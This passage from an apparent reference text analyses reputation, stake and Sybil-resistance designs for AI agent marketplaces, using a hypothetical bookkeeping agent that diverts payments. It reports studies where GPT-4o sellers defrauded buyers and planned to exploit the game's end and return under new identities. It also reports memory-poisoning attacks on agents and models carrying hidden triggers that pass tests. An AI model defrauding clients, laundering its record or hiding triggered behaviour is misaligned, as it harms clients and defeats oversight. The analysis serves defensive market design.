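Tally now has the same position in the network as Ledger, and Shill has the same position as the café, so a symmetric function must give both members of each pair the same score. Before the attack, nobody trusted Tally, and any useful function would have ranked it below Ledger.

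Suppose instead that the café scores agents from its own position. It treats each link as a pipe that can carry one unit of trust. An agent's score is the maximum flow, the most trust that could reach it from the café.

| Agent | Number of agents that trust it | Maximum flow from the café |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 0 | Starting point |
| Ledger | 1 | 1 |
| Wholesaler | 2 | 1 |
| Tally | 1 | 0 |
| Shill | 0 | 0 |

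Tally and Shill get 0 because no pipe leads to them from the café, and adding a thousand more accounts like Shill would not change that. Maximum flow is asymmetric because it gives the café a special position. Cheng and Friedman describe a family of functions based on paths and flows that can resist Sybil attacks in this way.

Now suppose Tally does one honest job for the café and earns a direct link of capacity 1. Its score rises to 1, and fake accounts cannot raise it further, because all trust that reaches Tally from the café has to pass through that link. Tally can still improve its rank by lowering other agents' scores. The wholesaler now has a score of 2, with one unit of trust arriving through Ledger and one through Tally. If Tally withdraws its trust from the wholesaler, the wholesaler's score falls to 1, level with Tally's. According to Loiseau, a function called PathRank prevents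 this too. It scores each agent by its single best path from the starting point, so any agent that depends on Tally for its best path already ranks below Tally.

Asymmetric scores have two drawbacks. An honest newcomer without a link to the café gets 0, the same score as Shill. Observers who start from different contacts can also judge the same agent differently, and this kind of disagreement undermined cooperation in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

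### Shared starting points

Observers can avoid that disagreement by sharing a starting point. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes such a system for file sharing, where many users were offering fake files. Each user's computer, or peer, rates the others by good downloads minus bad ones, changes negative totals to 0, and scales its ratings to add up to 1. A peer's overall score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's overall score. The system recalculates the scores until they settle.

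By itself, this method would reward a ring of cheats who rate only each other, because trust that entered the ring would never leave. EigenTrust therefore sends a fixed share of all trust, a, in every round to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the people who built the network. If t is the list of scores, C the table of ratings and p the list of pre-trusted peers, each round replaces t with (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

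Kamvar and colleagues tested this in simulations. With 40% of peers in a malicious ring, about 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random, and about 10% were fake when they used EigenTrust. Honest peers' mistakes alone would have made 5% of downloads fake. Without the pre-trusted peers, the ring's scores rose sharply, so the protection depends on choosing those few peers well.

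Even with them, a ring can gain trust. By the formula above, a cheat and one fake account that pass all their trust back and forth together hold 1/a times the trust that comes in from outside, or five times as much if a is 0.2.

The most effective attack in the simulations used spies, peers that always supplied good files and then gave all their trust to cheats. Around 500 good uploads by spies led to about 5,000 fake downloads, while cheats who mixed good and bad files managed only about 2,500 for the same effort. Watching the spies' uploads would not have exposed them, because they never supplied a bad file. An operator could easily assign copies of one agent to the two roles of spy and cheat.

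EigenTrust also reserves 10% of downloads for peers with a score of 0, so that newcomers can earn a reputation. An attacker who can create identities for free can fill that pool with thousands of names, send one fake file under each, and then replace that name with a new one. Honest newcomers are then rarely chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each entrant solve a puzzle that computers cannot, such as reading distorted text. This would not work in a market for AI agents, because it would keep out honest agents too.

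### Limiting what a whole group of fake accounts can gain

Maximum flow limits each account's score, but a group of accounts can still profit. If Tally has earned a score of 1 from the café, it can declare trust in 100 Shills. Each Shill also gets a score of 1, because the function computes each score separately. If the café gives credit to anyone with a score of 1, Tally's operator can collect credit 101 times after one honest job.

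Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, set a stricter standard to deal with this. They add up everything that the attacker's accounts gain and divide it by what the attacker earned through honest work. An attack is "strongly beneficial" if this ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds accounts. They prove that a reputation function prevents such attacks, measured in reputation scores, if it meets five requirements:

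- An agent scores above 0 only if a chain of reported work connects it to the agent doing the scoring.
- All the accounts that one attacker vouches for side by side score no more in total than a single account would.
- If accounts vouch for each other in a chain, their scores add up to a finite total however long the chain gets.
- An agent that several paths lead to scores no more than the sum of what each path would give it alone.
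- Trust that passes along a path is never greater than the trust at its weakest link.

Maximum flow fails the second requirement. A function that meets it has to treat real and fake accounts alike, because it can't distinguish them. If Ledger truthfully recommends ten good bookkeepers, all ten have to share roughly the score that one would have received. Stannat and colleagues accept that some honest agents will score lower than they deserve and so have less reason to cooperate.

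A limit on scores may also fail to limit what the attacker can take. Under a version of PageRank with a fixed starting point, no score can exceed 1, but an attacker may still use a high score to obtain any amount of work from others. Stannat and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, that limited scores lead to limited gains, before their result covers work as well. Whether that holds depends on how a marketplace uses its scores. Always hiring the top-ranked agent is risky, since a small advantage in score then brings all the business. (Later sections cover how common Sybil activity is in agent registries, and designs meant to resist it.)

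### Names that change hands

So far, each name has kept the same operator. Economists have also studied what happens when a name quietly changes owners, which is similar to an operator swapping an agent's model.

Friedman and Resnick describe two models by Steven Tadelis. In the first, from 1999, sellers can trade names, and a name may pass from a more skilled seller to a less skilled one. Clients then learn less from a good record, but they still learn something. In the second, from 2000, the chance to sell a name privately gives owners a reason to behave well until they leave. This weakens the last-round problem from the previous section. An operator who plans to shut Tally down next month has no future clients to lose, but does have a well-rated account to sell, and a buyer needs only the login or key to take it over.

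In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), George Mailath and Larry Samuelson examined firms whose owners sometimes change without clients noticing. Competent owners can choose whether to make an effort, while inept owners always do poor work. Hidden changes of owner can help preserve the incentive to make an effort. If owners never changed, clients would eventually become almost certain that a firm with a long good record was competent. They would blame a bad result on luck, so the owner could start to make less effort. When an inept owner might have just taken over, clients take bad results more seriously, which gives a competent owner a reason to keep making an effort.

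In the model, competent owners tend to buy names with average reputations and improve them, whereas an inept owner may prefer to buy a name with an excellent reputation and deplete it. A very good record that has recently changed owners is therefore a reason for caution.

Old ratings of an AI agent should count for less when its operator can change the model secretly. Suppose there is a 1% chance before each job that Tally's operator changes the model. The chance that today's model also did the job 100 jobs ago is about 37%, and for the job 400 jobs ago it is about 2%. Tally's 400 good jobs give a lot of evidence about the operator's choices, but only the most recent ones give much evidence about the current model. A marketplace that knew when the model changed could weigh the ratings much better.

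### Cheats who move on

A cheat can keep its name and still escape its reputation by finding partners who haven't heard of it. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Organisms* (Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar, 1993) models free riders who exploit one partner until it stops cooperating and then look for another. This mobility makes it harder for cooperation to evolve. Free riders do best when they can find new partners quickly, and worse when individuals gossip or are suspicious of strangers.

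In a simplified model, whether a free rider gains more than a cooperator depends on how long it takes to find a new partner. Someone who stays with a partner and cooperates gains b − c per round. A free rider gains b per round for k rounds, until the partner catches on, and then spends s rounds searching and gaining nothing. The free rider's average gain per round is kb/(k + s), which exceeds b − c if s is less than kc/(b − c). If partners take four rounds to catch on and c = 1, the free rider gains more when the search takes less than one round with b = 5, or less than four rounds with b = 2.

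An animal may have to travel for days to find a new partner, but an agent can send an offer to a thousand strangers in a second, so s is close to 0 unless something slows the search. Marketplaces that share their records make the search longer, because a cheat has to look for the few clients who don't check. Suspicion of newcomers also makes it longer, but it imposes the same kind of dues on honest newcomers as free names do.

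### What copying adds

The rest of this section is this reference's own reasoning, not a set of published results.

An operator who drops a name can quickly put a copy of the same agent to work under a new one. Copies also make more convincing fake reviewers than empty accounts, because they can hire each other, do real work, and write detailed and varied reviews of it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random, so a newcomer has to pay its dues to strangers. In an open marketplace, Tally's operator can have new copies work for older ones at a discount, so the dues go to the operator's own accounts. The new names soon look established, and the operator pays for some computing and the marketplace's commission. Dues therefore work only if a newcomer has to pay them to someone independent, which requires solving Douceur's problem of telling operators apart.

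Finally, copies build a record faster. If a marketplace trusts an agent after 400 good jobs, a single copy doing three jobs a day needs more than four months. A hundred copies under the same name need less than two days. This helps an honest operator get through probation quickly. But clients may need weeks to notice a diverted payment, as the wholesaler did, so all 400 jobs would count as good before anyone could complain. Probation for copied agents should therefore require enough time for complaints to arrive, as well as a number of jobs.

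### Pooling the records of recognised copies

If outsiders can recognise copies, they can pool the copies' records. Suppose Tally's operator runs 20 copies under separate names and each has done 20 jobs without a complaint. A build that diverted 1% of payments would complete 20 jobs cleanly about 82% of the time, so one copy's record is weak evidence that the build doesn't divert payments. It would complete all 400 jobs cleanly only about 2% of the time, so the pooled record is much stronger evidence, provided that all the copies are the same build and do similar work.

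Pooling can also deter misconduct. Suppose each of an operator's 20 copies could steal $9,000 once, clients have a 50% chance of detecting each theft, and a copy that keeps a clean record will earn the operator another $4,000. If records are separate, a detected theft costs the operator one copy's future profit. If they are pooled, clients abandon all 20 copies after a single detection. The table shows the operator's expected gain from stealing when each copy's future profit is $4,000 and when it is $10,000.

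| Future profit per copy | Records | One copy steals | All 20 steal at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | Separate | +$7,000 | +$140,000 |
| $4,000 | Pooled | −$31,000 | +$100,000 |
| $10,000 | Separate | +$4,000 | +$80,000 |
| $10,000 | Pooled | −$91,000 | −$20,000 |

Pooling makes a single theft a very bad idea in both cases, because it puts 20 copies' profits at risk. But the operator can lose those profits only once. If every copy steals on the same day, before any complaint arrives, the first few thefts make detection almost certain, so each additional theft brings in $9,000 and adds hardly any punishment.

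In general, let g be the gain from one theft, V the future profit per copy, d the chance of detecting each theft and N the number of copies. With pooled records, a single theft doesn't pay if g is less than dNV, a limit that rises with every copy. If all the copies steal, the operator gains Ng and loses at most NV. N cancels out, so pooling cannot deter mass theft if g is greater than V. Pooling still helps a little, because somebody is almost certain to notice at least one of 20 thefts. This is why pooled records deter the mass theft when each copy is worth $10,000, while separate records do not.

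Pooling also means the operator does best by stealing with either none of the copies or all of them. With copies worth $4,000 each, stealing with five would lose about $32,500 on average, while stealing with all 20 gains $100,000. Clients would see fewer isolated thefts, and a long quiet period would not rule out a large coordinated one. Preventing that requires a smaller g. One way to reduce g is to limit how much money all the copies together can move before clients have had time to check.

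These figures apply only if one operator owns all the copies. Suppose 20 separate firms each run one copy of the same build. A firm that steals still gains $9,000 and expects to lose $2,000, as it would with separate records, but the other 19 firms expect to lose $38,000 between them. Pooling by build then punishes honest firms without giving a dishonest one any extra reason not to steal. Pooling can still make sense as a warning if the fault lies in the build, such as a tendency to accept forged invoices that every copy shares. If the fault lies in one firm's instructions, the complaint should go on that firm's record.

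Jean Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled groups whose members share a reputation because outsiders have only partial information about each individual. When a group has a bad name, outsiders offer little even to its honest members, who then have less to lose by cheating. The bad name can therefore outlast the members who earned it and harm those who join later. An honest firm that adopts a build with a bad pooled record would be in a similar position. It could switch builds more easily than a person can leave a profession, but a dishonest firm could do the same.

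Larger pools are also more exposed to false complaints. If each copy has a 1% chance of receiving one in a given month, a pool of 20 has about an 18% chance of at least one, and a pool of 1,000 is almost certain to get several. If clients abandoned a whole pool after one complaint, they would soon have no large operators left to hire, and a competitor could ruin any large operator with one false complaint. It would be better to judge a large pool by its rate of confirmed complaints, although a dishonest operator could then hide a few thefts among thousands of honest jobs.

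## Theory: when it pays to cheat and start again

Tally's $9,000 theft was too large for newcomers' dues to cancel, so whether the theft pays depends on what else the operator loses along with the name. Economists treat a good name as capital. It brings in income for as long as the owner keeps it, and the owner can also cash it in.

### Reputation as capital

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when firms would keep promises that no court could enforce. In their model, customers tell each other about bad goods at once, so a firm that cheats can never again sell at the high-quality price. Firms still cheat if competition has pushed that price down to cost, because they then have no future profit to lose. They stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profit is worth more than the gain from cheating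 once.

A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price still deters cheating unless a cheating firm can expand its output enormously. At an interest rate of 5%, the increase would have to be more than 20 times the firm's honest output. Few manufacturers could manage that, but an operator with enough willing clients could start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a cheat can't return to the industry under a new name.

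Online drug markets closely resemble this setting because a cheated buyer can't sue. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) found that established sellers with high ratings charged 20% more than established sellers with low ones, and that bad sellers left instead of accepting lower prices. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that an eBay seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%. Later negative ratings came 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers also got more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Some may have stopped taking care once they decided to leave, although a failing business could explain both the complaints and the departure.

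### A model in which cheats can return

*Tempting the Agent*, by Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli, models an agent that can return after cheating. The paper describes an agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. The reputation level F is the agent's average score, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports that score. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent, which rises with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. In the paper's simulations, v is the square root of F × M, so a score of 0.9 brings a volume of 0.9 if maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.19 if maturity is 0.04.

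In each period, the agent's controller chooses between honest service and theft. An honest agent also chooses a quality of work, q, which costs money now and raises F later. A thief takes part of the money in its hands and starts the next period with a much worse record. The payoffs for the period are:

- Theft: (θ − κS)v − κR
- Honest service: fv − aκSv − c(q)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Tally |
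|---|---|---|
| v | Money that clients entrust to the agent in one period | 1, standing for $15,000 a month |
| θ | Share of that money the agent could steal | 0.6, or $9,000 |
| f | Fee, as a share of the money | 0.1, or $1,500 |
| κS | Stake, as a share of the money, which a thief forfeits | Worked out below |
| κR | Cost of starting again | 0.1, or $1,500 |
| a | Cost of tying up each dollar of stake for one period | 0.05 |
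| c(q) | Cost of working at quality q | 0 for now |

If Tally's good record doubles its business, it doubles both the fees the operator would lose by stealing and the money the operator could steal. A better record can therefore make theft either less or more tempting.

The darknet market Evolution shows how much a good reputation can give an operator the chance to steal. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as the largest platform of its kind, with a reputation for stability and professionalism. Buyers and sellers kept bitcoins in accounts that the administrators controlled, until the administrators took the money and shut the site. Traders took two or three days to begin to realise what had happened. Honest sellers who moved to a rival market had to open new accounts there and lost their ratings.

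### The stake that stops a theft this month

Suppose the operator cares only about this month. Leaving aside the cost of quality, theft beats honest service by [θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR. The advantage disappears when the stake reaches

κS = (θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a).

For Tally this is (0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1)/0.95, or about 0.42. With a stake of about $6,300, the operator ends the month with roughly $1,200 either way.

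The required share is smaller for an agent that handles less money, because starting again costs the same however little the agent stole. The share is 32% at half of Tally's volume and zero at a fifth. If new names are free, it is 53% at any volume.

This threshold prevents theft but gives the operator no reason to do good work, because it only makes stealing less profitable than the cheapest work that still counts as honest. In the paper's simulations, the best possible work costs 0.125 per period. If Tally's operator paid that much, the stake would need to be about 55% before good work paid better than theft that month.

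The formula also leaves out future income. An operator who expects years of fees from Tally has more to lose than this month's $1,500, so a smaller stake may be enough.

### A new name or a damaged one

The value of Tally's future business after a theft depends on what the marketplace does with its record. Suppose the marketplace treats the theft as one more bad review, with a weight of 10% in Tally's score. If F and M were both 0.9, F falls to 0.81 and M hardly changes, so Tally keeps about 95% of its business. If the marketplace instead cancels the record, Tally restarts with a newcomer's volume, which is 0.01 in the paper's simulations.

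Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the value of each future record stays the same, theft never becomes less attractive when more of the record survives it. Forcing a thief to start again therefore deters theft better than slightly lowering an average score, but somebody has to establish the theft and link it to the name.

The proof compares two rules a marketplace might impose. In practice, the operator can often choose between them, and will keep the old name if it still brings in business and drop it otherwise.

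### When future income counts

The full model includes a discount factor, β, which works like γ in the earlier models. With β = 0.9, a steady income of $1 a month is worth $10 today, and with β = 0.8 it is worth $5.

No simple formula covers every case, so Gatta and colleagues first study records that change very slowly. In the extreme case an honest agent keeps its present volume forever, and a thief stays at the newcomer's volume forever. Temptation then grows with volume if

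θ − κS > (f − aκS)/(1 − β).

The left side is what a thief keeps from each dollar of monthly business after losing the stake. The right side is what an honest agent earns from that dollar over its whole future, after paying for the stake. Without a stake, Tally's operator compares 0.6 with 0.1/(1 − β). When β = 0.9, the second number is 1, so a better record gives the operator more reason to stay honest. When β = 0.8, it is 0.5, so a better record makes theft more tempting.

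The table applies the paper's formulas to Tally, with a volume of $150 a month after a theft. A β of 0 means the operator ignores the future, as in the one-month calculation.

| β | When theft pays without a stake | Stake that prevents it up to $15,000 a month | When theft pays if new names are free and there is no stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | None needed | Below about $2,000 a month |
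| 0.8 | Above $14,400 a month | 0.5% | Always |
| 0.75 | Above about $7,300 a month | 13% | Always |
| 0 | Above $3,000 a month | 42% | Always |

With β = 0.75, the operator runs Tally honestly while it is small and robs its clients once it handles more than about $7,300 a month. Clients who check the record before then see nothing wrong. A stake of 13% would be enough to prevent this, while an operator who ignores the future would need a stake of 42%.

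If names are free and the operator is patient, an established agent stays honest, while an agent with little business steals what it can, restarts and steals again. This result depends heavily on the assumption that records hardly change. If records could grow, a newcomer would have more reason to be honest, but a thief could also rebuild its record sooner.

If a is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, because an honest agent pays every month to tie up its stake, whereas a thief loses it once. In the slow-record case, however, as long as the fee f is greater than a, a larger stake never makes theft more profitable than honesty at a record where honesty was more profitable before.

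Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model by computer for a grid of 300 × 300 possible records. They assumed that a thief could take 70% of the money and that honest agents earned a 6% fee. Larger stakes, more patience and forcing thieves to restart generally shrank the range of records at which theft pays. These results measure the share of possible records, which may differ greatly from the share of agents that would steal, because real agents are not spread evenly across the grid.

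The simple formula was almost exact when each period changed the record by 0.1%. It became less accurate as that figure rose towards 20%, and the temptation to cheat then grew with reputation in some parts of the grid and fell in others. Marketplaces that weight recent reviews heavily are in the second case, so they can't assume that a better record always pushes incentives the same way.

### What stakes cost honest agents

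Stakes can also make honest work worse. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that never steal, a larger stake never raises the quality they choose and may lower it. The reward for good work is later business, which the stake makes less profitable. With a 42% stake, Tally's operator keeps about 7.9 cents of each dollar handled instead of 10, so it has less reason to spend money on checking invoices. Quality also tends to fall as the score rises, because a further improvement brings in less new business. It tends to rise with maturity, since a good score attracts more clients when a long record supports it.

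The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still prevents theft. A marketplace can also reduce the cost of staking by paying interest on deposits, or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

Agents with thin margins may not be able to afford a stake. If Tally charged 2% instead of 10%, the one-month formula would give a stake of about 51%. Tying up that much money would cost 2.5% of the business, which is more than the fee. Gatta and colleagues leave such cases for later work, and note that excessive stakes could encourage theft.

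*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of governance for economies of AI agents, has the same difficulty. It calculates the required stake by dividing the value at risk by the chance of detection and by the share of the stake that a cheat forfeits, then recommends tripling the result for safety. It accepts that only operators with cheap capital could take on its riskiest jobs. As one remedy, it suggests that small operators pool their stakes, but pooling weakens the deterrent if other members bear most of the loss when one of them steals.

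### Luck and uneven workloads

The model replaces chance with averages, so an honest agent's record improves smoothly and its volume depends only on that record. Real agents have good and bad months, so a thief can wait for a good one before stealing.

Suppose Tally usually handles $7,500 a month and β is 0.8. According to the table, its operator would stay honest at that volume. But a busy month raises the amount the operator could steal without raising future fees. If $9,000 came in one month and business then returned to normal, theft would be more profitable than staying honest. Random variation in job size therefore makes theft more likely, unless the stake grows with the size of each job or the marketplace limits how much an agent can handle at once.

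*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a deliberate version, in which a seller completes many small sales honestly and then cheats on a very large one. It cites work by Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen, who defeated every trust model they examined by combining this tactic with others, such as re-entering under a new name.

### Controllers that don't maximise profit

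*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether language models behave like the controller in the theoretical model. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all using GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers could advertise cheap goods as high quality and earn $6 per item instead of $4. Buyers had enough money to buy everything, so sellers lost no business from bad ratings, and a seller that maximised profit would have cheated on every sale.

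On average over five runs, about 13% of sales were fraudulent. The share fell to about 3% when sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which a cheated buyer could win by paying a $1 fee to challenge the claim. The researchers calculated that such a deposit makes cheating unprofitable if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, cheating was about as common with deposits as without them.

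The sellers' stated plans fit the theory better than their actions did. When researchers questioned them before they acted, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, and 63% to return under a new identity. GPT-4o is an old model, and a more capable one might carry out more of its plans.

Restraint of this kind makes theft rarer than the model predicts, but errors make it more common, because an agent fooled by a forged invoice will send the money away no matter how large the stake. The stake can still compensate the client, and it gives the operator a reason to protect the agent against forgeries.

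### Thefts that nobody recognises

Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief always loses the stake. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which proposes an accountability system for supply chains, calculates the stake needed when detection is uncertain. If a detected liar loses the gain as well as the stake, deterring a lie that has a 20% chance of detection requires a stake of more than four times the gain. If the liar keeps the gain, as a thief who has already moved the money usually does, the stake must be more than five times the gain.

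If the chance of detection is d, and only a detected thief has to restart, the threshold in the one-month formula becomes (θ − f − dκR/v)/(d − a). For Tally, the threshold rises from 42% to 100% when clients detect half of all thefts, and to almost 240% when they detect a quarter. Slow detection has a similar effect. If clients need two months to notice a missing payment, the operator can steal for two months, so the stake has to cover both months and stay locked until clients have had time to complain.

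Some misconduct cannot be detected from reports alone. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, study landowners who earn credits for carbon in their soil and can raise the readings by drying the ground first. If dryness shifts every sensor's reading by the same amount, the readings look exactly like those from soil with more carbon. Song and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the reports can then deter the fraud, provided the rule never pays honest landowners less for having more carbon. Sensors that respond differently to dryness can expose the fraud. A marketplace that had copies of one model check each other's bookkeeping could have a similar problem, because a forged invoice that fools one copy would probably fool them all.

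Stakes can help prevent the mass theft described in the previous section. In that example, 20 pooled copies, each worth $4,000 in future profit, steal $9,000 each at the same time, and clients almost certainly detect at least one theft. If the operator lost all 20 stakes after one proven theft, a stake of just over $5,000 per copy would make the plan unprofitable. If clients had to prove each theft separately and succeeded half the time, the stake would have to exceed $10,000 per copy.

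### False accusations

In the model, only thieves lose their stakes. If witnesses make false accusations, honest operators sometimes lose theirs too. This makes honesty less valuable, so a larger stake is needed to prevent theft. The larger stake makes each false accusation cost honest operators more.

Suppose clients detect half of all thefts, and an honest agent has a 5% chance each month of losing its stake and having to restart because of a false accusation. Tally's one-month threshold then rises from 100% to about 114%. At that level, theft no longer pays better than honest work, but honest work loses the operator about $280 a month, so an operator who looked only at the monthly accounts would close the business.

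*BE-CTDE* (2026) proposes a scheme for groups of agents that learn together, in which a detector flags suspicious agents. Flagged agents lose their entire stake for the round, while the others get theirs back with a reward. Such a scheme can tolerate few wrong flags. If the total reward were 5% of the stake, an honest agent would lose money on average once the detector wrongly flagged it in more than about one round in 21. The unflagged agents also share part of the forfeited stakes. If rivals in a marketplace could report each other, a rule like that would pay them to make false accusations.

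## Argument: whether a name still means anything when an agent's parts can be swapped

Every model so far has assumed that a record belongs to someone who will still be there to gain or lose by it. Hu and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language-model agents. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. The score is attached to a name, but a different agent may act under that name each time. They conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for such agents, however well a marketplace designs it.

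### Four properties and what they break

The argument rests on four properties of agents, one of which is that their parts are swappable. Hu and colleagues liken this to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every plank. They complain that existing identity schemes check the name and ignore the configuration behind it. Other researchers have proposed identifiers like aircraft tail numbers, but tail numbers work because changes to an aircraft leave traces and require a new certificate.

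An agent's persona, the character it presents, can also be changed. The same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. In one experiment the paper cites, assigning a persona to a model made its output up to six times as toxic.

An agent's memory can be detached from the agent. Because the weights stay fixed, anything the agent learns from a punishment is stored in its context or in a separate memory store, which the operator can edit or wipe. Outsiders can tamper with that store too. In one attack, sending queries to agents was enough to plant false memories 98.2% of the time.

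Finally, copying is free, so an operator can replace a punished agent with an identical one in seconds. According to Hu and colleagues, these properties together break all eight preconditions from the first section.

| What becomes impossible | Properties responsible | Preconditions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Swappable parts, free copying | Persistent identity, costly identities |
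| Predicting its behaviour | Swappable parts, changeable persona | Steady behaviour, repeated dealings, observability |
| Correcting it | Detachable memory, free copying | Memory, sensitivity to sanctions, onlookers who learn |

They add that a score can then do more harm than no score. Clients give more important jobs to a highly rated agent, although the rating is poor evidence about the build now doing the work. People also blame the score, which nobody is responsible for, instead of the operator, whom a regulator could act against.

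### Three ways to launder a record

The paper describes three ways to separate a record from the conduct behind it. In config-swap laundering, the operator changes what runs under a name but keeps its rating. Clean-slate laundering is the paper's term for whitewashing. In fork laundering, an outsider copies a trusted agent and uses the resemblance to gain trust.

Clients have some defence against the last two. They can see that a name is new, and they can check whether a copy holds Tally's cryptographic key. But they normally can't tell when Tally's model has been swapped.

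For this reason, a provider's silent update is a better example for Hu and colleagues than any clone. The operator may not know about the update either. *How to Count AIs*, a legal paper (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model eager to please but left its name unchanged. OpenAI said afterwards that this behavior had included validating users' doubts and reinforcing their negative emotions. After a similar update, Tally might start agreeing with any supplier who insists that an invoice is still unpaid. A stake could not have deterred this change, because nobody would have planned it, but the stake would give the operator a reason to choose a provider that offers versions that don't change.

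The argument from copying is weaker, partly because the theorems it relies on don't prove enough to support it. Early in the paper, Hu and colleagues state these theorems correctly, for instance that no *symmetric* reputation function can resist fake accounts. Later they write that no reputation function at all can do this for agents, and that cooperation collapses when names are free. But scores that start from a trusted agent can resist fake accounts, and in the earlier worked example with free names, newcomers' dues preserved about 95% of the benefits of cooperation. The theorems also apply to human traders on eBay, so they can't show that language models are a special case. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they count this as economic regulation, not reputation.

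### Informing partners

Whether an agent responds to sanctions, and whether onlookers learn from them, matters only for deterrence. A record can inform people without changing what it describes, as the reviews of *Gigli* did. Tally's record can help the florist only if the build keeps behaving in roughly the same way and clients know when the build changes.

Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish reputation as trust, which concerns an agent's inner commitments, from reputation as reliance, which only predicts what the agent will do. They say reputation as trust is impossible for agents, while reputation as reliance is degraded but still possible.

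How much updates weaken a name's meaning depends on how fast clients can collect new evidence. Suppose Tally's provider updates the model every three months, and clients then ignore all older ratings. If one copy does three jobs a day, a build that diverted a payment on 1% of jobs would have about a 40% chance of getting through its first month without an incident, and about a 7% chance of getting through all three. A single copy would therefore barely establish a record before the next update. But a hundred copies under the same name do 300 jobs in a day, and the faulty build would have only about a 5% chance of doing them all without an incident. Copying can repair some of the damage that updates do, although clients may need weeks to notice a diverted payment.

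The paper answers the objection that models are becoming more stable. It replies that better training may steady a model's persona, but an agent's parts can still be swapped and the agent can still be copied easily, and that good behaviour belongs to one particular configuration. This is correct, but it is also a reason to keep a separate record for each configuration. The paper also cites a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. The proof doesn't show how often clients will come across such a prompt, but a record of real jobs would help them estimate this.

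Another objection is that memory will improve. If agents could keep learning after release, a punishment might have a lasting effect. Hu and colleagues answer that such agents would also keep changing, so their past would be a worse guide to their future. By the same reasoning, a past record is better evidence about today's agents. Because their weights are fixed, they can't learn from punishment, which weakens deterrence, but their weights can't gradually pick up bad habits either.

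Deception is harder to deal with. The paper describes models that behave well in tests but change their behavior when they encounter a trigger, and argues that a score for such an agent is misleading, whereas a score for a person would only be imprecise. Ratings have one advantage over tests here because they come from real jobs. But they can't expose an agent that waits for a payment large enough to be worth stealing, so clients would still need the limits on job size discussed earlier.

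Two passages in the paper suggest that its conclusion is too strong. One attributes the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents, to lasting identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. The paper also recommends tying each agent's identity to its exact build and resetting its reputation whenever the build changes, which assumes that a build can have a reputation. If agents can have reputations under the right conditions, the remaining question is how many markets can provide those conditions.

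### Deterring whoever controls the agent

Hu and colleagues argue that none of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's four justifications for punishment applies to an agent. Punishment can't deter an agent that doesn't carry fear of it from one session to the next. Retribution makes no sense because an agent can't suffer. Nobody can take an agent out of circulation if an identical copy can start in seconds, and an agent can't reform through experience.

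Three of these justifications apply if the target is the operator or the build. An operator who expects years of fees has a reason to avoid losing them. A marketplace can ban a whole build, or everything from one operator, instead of a single copy. The operator can reform Tally by correcting its instructions. The paper regards such changes as a technical process rather than moral growth, but the florist only needs the payments to arrive. Retribution seems to require someone who can suffer, but reputation can work without retribution.

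Companies are an obvious counterexample, since they have reputations but no bodies. The paper's reply is that every company involves people with bodies. Shareholders can lose money, executives can be prosecuted and employees can lose their jobs. Perrier and Bennett's *Position* (2025), which is also sceptical about the identity of language-model agents, instead attributes companies' identity to stable institutions such as the law. Under either explanation, Tally could have a reputation too, because its owners can lose money and a marketplace can register it.

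The remaining case is agents whose owners are missing or have little control. When critics suggest holding the operator responsible, Hu and colleagues reply that this becomes harder as chains of delegation grow longer, as described in the first section. They call the person who takes the blame at the end of such a chain a "moral crumple zone". Their examples of agents with no one behind them include blockchain agents that control their own wallets and create new agents.

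A long chain weakens deterrence but doesn't remove it. A firm that can't supervise Tally can still decide which bookkeeping agents its own agent may hire, limit what they can spend and demand compensation when they fail. It has a reason to do this if clients blame it for its subcontractors' mistakes.

The paper gives examples of agents with no one behind them but doesn't estimate how much business they do. Clients could also refuse to deal with any agent that has no verified operator. An agent that pays for its own servers is in one way easier to discipline than Tally, because it has to stop when its customers leave and its money runs out. This would work even if the agent didn't remember what it did wrong.

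### A company that outlasts its agents

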